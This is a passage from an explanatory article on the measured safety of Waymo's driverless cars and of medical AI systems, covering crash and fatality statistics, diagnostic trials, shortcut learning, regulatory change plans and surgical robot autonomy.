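| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin figure comes from two crashes in little more than half a million miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from almost 90% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than the benchmark.

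The overall result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement, because they excluded 308 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars as too minor to report. If they had counted them all, Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4, well above the human rate. But the companies reported police involvement in only 16% of all the incidents the researchers excluded. Adding 16% of Waymo's 308 would raise its rate to about 2.3, still 44% below the human rate.

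In San Francisco, the comparison depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers there, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from location, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's own rate, 0.67, is 90% below its benchmark but only about 50% below the figure from Teoh and colleagues. Both comparisons favour Waymo, but its percentages are less certain than they look.

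### How many people have died?

Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate, and acknowledges that its cars have not driven far enough to establish one. News reports describe two fatal crashes by June 2026:

- On 19 January 2025 in San Francisco, a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light and killed a person in one of them. That car was pushed into an empty Waymo, according to Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*
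- In September 2025 in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it turned off the road to park. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital, according to Understanding AI.

Waymo's category of serious crashes, which includes fatal ones, had three entries by June. If that count is complete, the fleet had been in two or three fatal crashes by then. It has since been in at least one more. In August 2026 in Dallas, a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

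A fleet needs to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is probably no worse than the average American driver. This figure comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the failure rate. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, rounded it to 300 million and expected Waymo to take about 20 years to drive that far at 50,000 rides a week. Waymo's fleet has since grown enough to cover 300 million miles in about a year and a half. With two deaths instead of none, a fleet needs about 578 million miles to show the same thing.

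Simple division can even make Waymo look worse than human drivers. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports a calculation by Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, who divided the 127 million miles Waymo had driven by late 2025 by its two fatal crashes. The result is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, compared with about one death per 80 million miles for American drivers.

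These two rates count deaths differently. If a crash between a Waymo and two other cars kills one person, the national rate counts that death against the miles of all three cars, while Raifman's counts it against the Waymo's miles alone. A fairer comparison counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes on both sides. Teoh and colleagues' data include 4,895 of these for human drivers in 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 271.3 million miles would be in about six fatal crashes, compared with Waymo's two or three.

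This evidence favours Waymo but does not meet the usual 95% standard, because a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time and three or fewer about 15% of the time.

Leaving out the two crashes because other drivers caused them would be fair only if the comparison also left out the fatal crashes that human drivers were in but didn't cause. Waymo would then have no deaths in 271.3 million miles, but the human rate would also be lower, and Waymo would need more miles to show that it matches that rate. Koopman has estimated that a clear comparison of deaths will take around 2 billion miles.

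A single crash can still change these totals noticeably. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that a crash involving two Waymo cars on 16 November 2026 left one person with life-threatening injuries. Police were still investigating how it happened.

### Slow streets, empty seats and remote help

David Zipper, a transport writer, interviewed several researchers who thought the published comparisons were unfair. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's Mcity, pointed out that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. The benchmark excludes freeways, which only partly addresses his objection. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of human drivers' crashes. This difference could explain some of the gap in serious injuries, but researchers can't correct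 for it because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit.

Koopman objected that many Waymo cars are empty. If an ordinary taxi has a passenger half the time, it carries an average of 1.5 people, including the driver. A robotaxi with the same passengers averages 0.5, so Koopman would expect a third as much harm to occupants even if it crashed as often. About half of the crashed Waymo cars in the IIHS study were empty. However, an airbag deploys whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's airbag crashes are down by as much as its injury crashes. Empty seats therefore can't explain most of the advantage.

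Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, so a study by the company's researchers and the insurer Swiss Re compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 86% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries. The reductions were only slightly larger against all cars, at 88% and 92%.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that safety claims should include information on how much people help the cars remotely. Waymo replied that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, had found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. The crash rate reflects the cars and their remote helpers together, and the audit doesn't show outsiders how many crashes the helpers prevented. That missing number matters less to a pedestrian, who is protected by the whole system, than to an engineer who wants to know how reliable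 the trained networks are.

Safer cars could still increase total crashes if they led to more driving. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* calculated that Waymo's cars drive 1.71 miles for each passenger mile, compared with 1.49 for New York's ride-hail cars. That is 15% more driving for the same trips. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a subway ride adds some risk.

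### The New York comparison

Robotaxis would mostly replace professional drivers, who may be safer than average. In July 2026, the advocacy group Open Plans and a research programme at Hunter College compared Waymo's national record with that of New York's taxis and ride-hail cars. They reported that Waymo's rate of crashes with deaths or serious injuries was 1.5 times that of the New York cars. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) gives the counts as 3 crashes for Waymo and 16 for the New York cars.

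The result was weak even if every figure was right. A rate 1.5 times as high means Waymo had three crashes when it would have had two at the New York rate. When the expected number is two, three or more crashes will happen about a third of the time. As Miller pointed out, one of Waymo's three crashes was the San Francisco crash in which the empty car was stopped at a red light.

The researchers then retracted the comparison, citing discrepancies in the city's data on serious crashes. In the corrected version, Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes than the New York cars and 87% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, according to *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026). Such a large change suggests that the first version had missed most of the New York cars' serious crashes.

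Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now describes Waymo's record as encouraging but still calls for more miles in more conditions. The same caution applies to the corrected figures, because they combine crashes from five other urban areas with New York's traffic. The proposal to use professional drivers as the benchmark remains reasonable, but Waymo says no public data would let it make that comparison across many kinds of crash.

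### Companies without a usable rate

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. American regulators require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo is the only large operator that volunteers enough mileage data to calculate a rate. Teoh and colleagues counted 10 crashes from 2021 to 2024 that involved cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and that a person might have reported to police. If those cars drove 10 million miles, their rate was 1 crash per million miles, which is lower than Waymo's, but if they drove only 2 million, it was 5 per million, which is higher than that of human drivers. Cruise had 50 such crashes before it closed, and its rate is uncertain for the same reason.

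Understanding AI also looked at other companies' reports from August 2025 to March 2026. Zoox had five crashes with injuries, some with a test driver on board. May Mobility, which runs shuttles in several small American cities, had two. In one, the safety driver fell asleep with a hand on the steering wheel. This kept the software from steering, and the vehicle hit a fire hydrant.

Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to March. Its robotaxi service was small, so this could reflect safe driving, little driving or both. Tesla also redacts the descriptions of its crashes, so outsiders can't judge them as the IIHS researchers judged Waymo's.

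We don't have the number of driverless car crashes in China. The government doesn't publish crash data, and Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, says that censors remove posts about crashes. Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, announced in February 2026 that its cars had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. In early April, its cars stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

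Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require mileage to be reported by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. They also warn that reading every crash report by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

### A steady average and new faults

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 82% in its data to December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026. Over roughly the same period, its cars passed stopped school buses, drove into floodwater and entered closed freeway lanes. These faults hardly affected the crash rate, because they caused few or no injuries on the streets it covers. An insurer could use the rate to estimate next year's claims, but an engineer couldn't use it to predict what the next fault will be.

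The published rates also combine every software version since the service began. Koopman has suggested that companies "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo replies that smaller groups of miles would give less certain results. That is true, but the same uncertainty means that a dangerous update could go unnoticed in the figures. The fleet drives about 50 million miles in three months. An update that doubled the rate of injury crashes would raise the expected number in that time from about 34 to 67, and the company would soon notice. An update that doubled only the rate of serious crashes would raise the expected number from about 0.6 to 1.1, an increase nobody could distinguish from chance.

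The confidence interval for Waymo's three serious crashes also assumes that crashes are independent. That is reasonable for human drivers, but cars that run the same software can all start making the same mistake at once. The stoppage in Wuhan affected vehicles across a whole city simultaneously.

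## How far do diagnosis and surgery rely on learned systems?

Diagnostic errors are far more common than fatal crashes, so medical researchers can measure a diagnostic network's error rate with a few hundred patients. A self-driving fleet has to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that its cars rarely kill anyone. A screening test that misses one case in eight can still be useful, because the people it replaces also miss cases and many patients would otherwise have no test. Clinicians also often have days to catch a network's mistake, rather than the seconds a driver has.

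A trial of such a test measures two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the test flags, so low sensitivity means missed disease. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the test clears, so low specificity means false alarms. If a test finds 87.2% of 198 patients who have a disease, the random error in that figure, at 95% confidence, is about

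1.96 × √(0.872 × 0.128 / 198) ≈ 4.7 percentage points

A few clinics can recruit that many patients. The result still applies only to patients and equipment like those in the trial, and several early medical systems failed because their developers had tested them in settings too similar to the ones where they were built.

### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in only 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. The team scored its networks by AUC, which is how often a network gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. The study of collapsed lungs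 used the same measure.

A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Much of the first score came from recognising the hospital. About 91% of the pneumonia images were from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others were from NIH. A program that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore gets 73% of random pairs right. Another 25% of pairs come from the same hospital, and it gets half of those right by luck:

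0.73 + ½ × 0.25 ≈ 0.86

Within a single hospital this trick is useless, and there the network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. So the network was not really worse in Indiana. It had looked better than it was on the mixture. (The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so that score is also rough.)

A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It partly used a metal token that technicians place beside the patient, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network separated Mount Sinai's ward images from its emergency images, classifying all 6,254 correctly. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with their colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they reviewed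 the images by hand.

They then tested whether unequal disease rates caused the problem by building training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The shortcut made the network look much better in the developers' own test but probably made it worse at other hospitals.

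Developers of COVID-19 detectors made the same mistake in a more extreme form. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied the design of several published networks. The training data contained 408 images of infected patients, mostly taken from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 images of uninfected patients from one American hospital. Any difference between the sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. On images from Spanish hospitals, the networks lost half their predictive performance.

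Heat maps suggested that the networks relied on the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray. The team checked this by swapping the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's images. This moved the networks' scores in the expected direction, and by more than swapping random patches of the same size. They also warned that testing at a new hospital can miss some shortcuts. If more men than women have a disease at both hospitals, a network that uses a patient's sex to predict the disease will appear accurate at both.

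Better data can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each designed to detect one kind of shortcut. They found shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in a public COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain shortcuts that none of the networks was designed to detect.

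### A sepsis alarm that hospitals had not checked

Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model when outsiders tested it. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes software for patient records, released the model in 2018. The model is much simpler than a neural network, since it calculates a risk score from a weighted sum of items in the record. But Epic fitted the weights to examples, so, as with a neural network, hospitals had trouble knowing how well it would work on their own patients.

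Researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2021. According to the NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung institute, 2,552 of 38,455 hospitalisations involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of those, or 67%. It raised alerts for 18% of all patients, or about 6,900 alerts for 843 real cases, so roughly seven of every eight alerts were false. The model's AUC was 0.63, which the researchers called "substantially worse" than Epic's own figure, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Only 7% of sepsis cases involved a patient whom the model flagged and clinicians had not given antibiotics in time.

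One likely cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the score partly repeated the doctor's suspicion. Epic removed this and other weaknesses in a second version in 2022. The new version combines many small decision trees and is adjusted to each hospital's past patients before use. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. At each site they set the score cut-off so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

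| Hospital system | AUC | Cut-off, out of 100 | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. But a hospital in Michigan that used Emory's cut-off of 37 would miss well over 40% of its cases, so each hospital still has to test the model on its own patients. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

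Counting errors per patient can also overstate the accuracy of an alarm that runs all day. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and a typical Michigan patient received 93 of them. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUC of 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately. The first figure measures how well the model sorts patients over a whole stay, while the second better reflects the situation of a nurse deciding whether to act on the latest score.

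### Eye screening without a doctor's reading

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any medical specialty to make a diagnostic decision without a clinician's interpretation. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the system reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist.

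Unlike the sepsis model, this diagnostic system went through a trial before release. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports that the developers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics and set the targets in advance. An independent reading centre determined the correct diagnoses from wider photographs and a second type of scan.

| | Result | 95% confidence interval | Target |
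|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | above 85% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | above 82.5% |
| Patients with usable photographs | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% | none given |

Specificity was clearly above its target. Sensitivity was also above its target, but its confidence interval extends below 85%, so the true sensitivity could be slightly below the target.

About 24% of the trial's participants had the disease. Among 1,000 patients with the same disease rate, the system would correctly refer 208, miss 30 and refer 71 who didn't need it. If only 5% of a clinic's patients had the disease and the system's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would correctly refer 44 out of 1,000, miss 6 and refer 88 unnecessarily. Two thirds of its referrals would then be false alarms.

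The two errors have different safeguards. An eye specialist soon corrects a false alarm at an extra appointment. Nobody checks a patient whom the system clears, so a missed case waits until the next screening. The disease usually progresses slowly, so this delay is tolerable, and the signs may be easier to see by then. However, the second screening isn't independent of the first.

"Autonomous" therefore has a narrow meaning here. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that the system decides whom to refer and leaves the final diagnosis to specialists. The manufacturer says that more than 1,000 clinics use the system and, unusually, accepts legal liability for its decisions. Other companies have followed with their own systems. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three more trials, with over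 1,200 patients, of one such system. Several of these researchers work for the company that makes it.

### One radiologist instead of two

A trial like IDx-DR's measures how often a system is right, not whether patients do better when a clinic uses it. To find that out, researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without the system. The largest such trial of AI in cancer screening is MASAI, which Lund University ran within Sweden's national breast screening programme.

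Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. A trial there randomly assigned 105,934 women, half to this standard method and half to screening with AI. In the AI group, a commercial system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. At least one radiologist therefore read every mammogram, and the system's main role was to select which ones got a second reading.

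The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate* reports that radiologists using AI did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers (338 instead of 262), with no increase in false positives. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily better, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years. The screening missed many of these.

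*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) reported the final result in January 2026. Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 for women screened without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). That is about 82 cases against 93, or 12% fewer. A difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance, and the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

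The trial was designed to test a more modest conclusion, non-inferiority. Its researchers decided beforehand to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did. The result supports replacing the second reading for most women. It is weaker evidence that AI prevents interval cancers, although *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that invasive ones fell by 16%.

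Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared before the next screening. Radiologists would probably have found some of the other 65 at that screening, in which case those women got an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused symptoms. Longer follow-up could show how many belong to each group.

### Approving updates before they exist

MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara, not the later versions a hospital might buy. Regulators face the same problem with every learned device. If the manufacturer has to apply again for each retraining, it may leave known faults in place to avoid the paperwork, but if it can retrain freely, the device gradually becomes different from the one that was approved.

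Since December 2022, American law has offered a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes its future updates when it first applies, and the FDA approves the plan along with the device. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

1. a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
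2. a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, with the results it must achieve
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they may affect one another

For example, a company that makes an eye-screening system might plan to retrain it for a new camera model. The protocol could require photographs from 1,000 new patients, a sensitivity of at least 85% and no loss of accuracy with the old camera. If the retrained network met these requirements, the company could release it without a new application. If the company also wanted the system to detect glaucoma, it would normally have to apply again, because that would change what the device is for.

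A plan is only as good as its tests. Suppose that a company retrains its network 20 times, that every version is slightly too inaccurate, and that each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The protocol therefore has to limit the number of attempts or count the failed ones. Even so, the method is stricter than American practice for cars, where a company can change its driving software without first getting the regulator's approval.

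By early 2026, the FDA had authorised at least 1,357 devices that use AI, about twice as many as by the end of 2022. Most help read medical images. Few were tested in a trial like MASAI or even IDx-DR's, because most manufacturers can get clearance by showing that a device is similar enough to one already on sale, often without a new study of patients.

### Diagnosing simulated patients

The systems described so far each look for one disease. In October 2026, Microsoft AI presented a much broader one, MAI-DxO, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) and a paper in *Science*. It uses language models to imitate a panel of doctors deciding what to ask the patient, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis.

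Microsoft tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a set of more typical emergency cases. All the patients were simulated. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the procedure. The system starts with a short summary and requests more information from a second language model, called the gatekeeper, which has the full case. If the system orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper invents a realistic result. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the true one and scores it from 1 to 5, where 4 or 5 counts as correct.

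| Correct diagnoses | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult cases, physicians with reference materials | 83% | 36% |
| Difficult cases, physicians without them | 83% | 22% |
| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

These figures come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), which adds that a version designed to save money still scored 81% on the difficult cases. The gap between the system and the physicians is far too large to be luck, but each physician worked alone as a generalist, while a real hospital would call in specialists for such puzzling patients. The journal also publishes cases because they have interesting answers, so a high score on them doesn't show how often the system would wrongly suspect a rare disease in someone with an ordinary headache. A screening trial measures that false-alarm rate.

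A simulated patient also answers every question clearly and can't deteriorate while waiting for a test. Microsoft plans to work with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study of real patients. The study will test how well the system sorts patients in emergency waiting rooms by urgency, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

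### Clinicians who trust a wrong answer

Most medical AI depends on a clinician to catch its mistakes. Suppose a network misses 10% of cancers, and a radiologist working alone would catch 80% of those. If the radiologist still catches 80% after seeing the network's answer, the two together miss 2% of cancers. If the radiologist trusts the answer too much and catches only 20%, they miss 8%, which is little better than the network alone.

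In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Germany showed that wrong suggestions attributed to AI can mislead even experienced radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 45%.

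Explaining a model's output may not protect clinicians from its errors. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested 457 clinicians on written cases of patients who were struggling to breathe. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate without a model and about 3 points more accurate with a good one. When the researchers gave them a model deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in very old patients, accuracy fell 11 points below the 73% baseline. With a heat map showing what the biased model had relied on, the drop was 9 points, but the 2-point improvement could be due to chance.

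Both experiments used far more wrong answers than a good product would give, so they measure how people react to errors but can't show the software's net effect in a clinic. MASAI is better evidence of the net effect because its results include any mammograms that radiologists misread by trusting the software.

People may also lose the skill they need to act as a safeguard. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. In 2025, researchers reported that doctors there, when working without the AI, found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, but the drop is large enough to matter if a clinic's AI system fails for a day.

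### Recalls and reports of harm

Once a device is in use, recalls give a rough record of its faults. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale examined 950 AI devices in 2025 and linked 60 of them, about 6%, to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and many of the recalled devices had reached the market without any reported clinical study. This suggests that early testing was too limited. The recalls are weaker evidence about neural networks in particular, because an AI device can also be recalled for a bad cable or a mistake in its ordinary code.

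In February 2026, Reuters investigated the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In the three years or so before the manufacturer added AI to the system in 2021, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. By November 2025, it had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, with at least 10 patients injured. In some of these cases, surgeons allegedly damaged an artery or the base of the skull after the system showed an instrument in the wrong place.

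The increase is alarming, but it can't establish that AI was the cause, because anyone can file such a report without proving what went wrong. As with Zoox's crashes, outsiders can't calculate a rate per operation, because the FDA doesn't publish how many operations used the system. The current manufacturer, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence linking the AI to the injuries.

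### What surgical robots do by themselves

TruDi only displays information, and most surgical robots have little more independence. With the widely used da Vinci robot, a surgeon sits at a console and controls every movement, while the machine scales the movements down and filters out tremor. Engineers describe a robot's independence on a scale from 0 to 5, which Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017:

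| Level | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the surgeon's movements |
| 1 | Assists or limits the surgeon's movements |
| 2 | Carries out a single task, such as a row of stitches, when the surgeon starts it |
| 3 | Proposes or follows a plan that the surgeon has approved |
| 4 | Makes medical decisions under a surgeon's supervision |
| 5 | Performs a whole operation without a surgeon |

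A 2024 review examined 49 surgical robots the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023. It placed 42 of them at level 1 autonomy and only three at level 3. The FDA listed just two of the 49 as using machine learning, so even the most autonomous robots mostly follow programmed rules.

One robot for knee replacements mills the bone by itself. The surgeon first approves a plan based on a scan, then watches with a stop button in hand. The robot doesn't need a trained network because bone is rigid. Once it has located the knee, it can use geometry to work out where to make every cut. Researchers have turned to learning for soft tissue because nobody can specify its shape in advance. A gallbladder, for example, stretches, slides and looks different in each patient.

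### Eight gallbladders

The best-known result is SRT-H, which Ji Woong Kim, Axel Krieger and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and Stanford published in 2025. They trained it to imitate surgeons during one 17-step phase of a gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon closes a duct and an artery with clips and then cuts them.

SRT-H has two trained networks. One takes the camera images and outputs the next step in words, such as placing a clip on the duct. The other turns those words and the images into movements of a da Vinci robot's arms. If a gripper misses its target, the first network can issue a correction, such as moving the arm to the left, before the procedure continues. A surgeon can read these instructions and could also replace one by speaking. But the words don't fully determine the movement, as with driving models that output reasons for their actions.

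The team tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders it had not seen in training. It completed every step on all eight without help, but it was slower than a surgeon. The gallbladders were outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing.

Eight successes are also very few. The formula for failure-free test driving, applied to eight trials, gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

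*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 31%

The robot could therefore fail in almost a third of such operations. Showing a failure rate below 5% would take 59 operations without a failure.

Human surgeons set a stricter standard, seriously injuring the bile duct in about three of every 1,000 gallbladder removals. A robot would need about 1,000 operations without such an injury to show that it probably does no worse. A trial of that size is feasible because American surgeons remove hundreds of thousands of gallbladders a year. But a surgeon would have to stand ready to take over in each operation, as a safety driver does in a test car, so the trial would measure the robot and the surgeon together.
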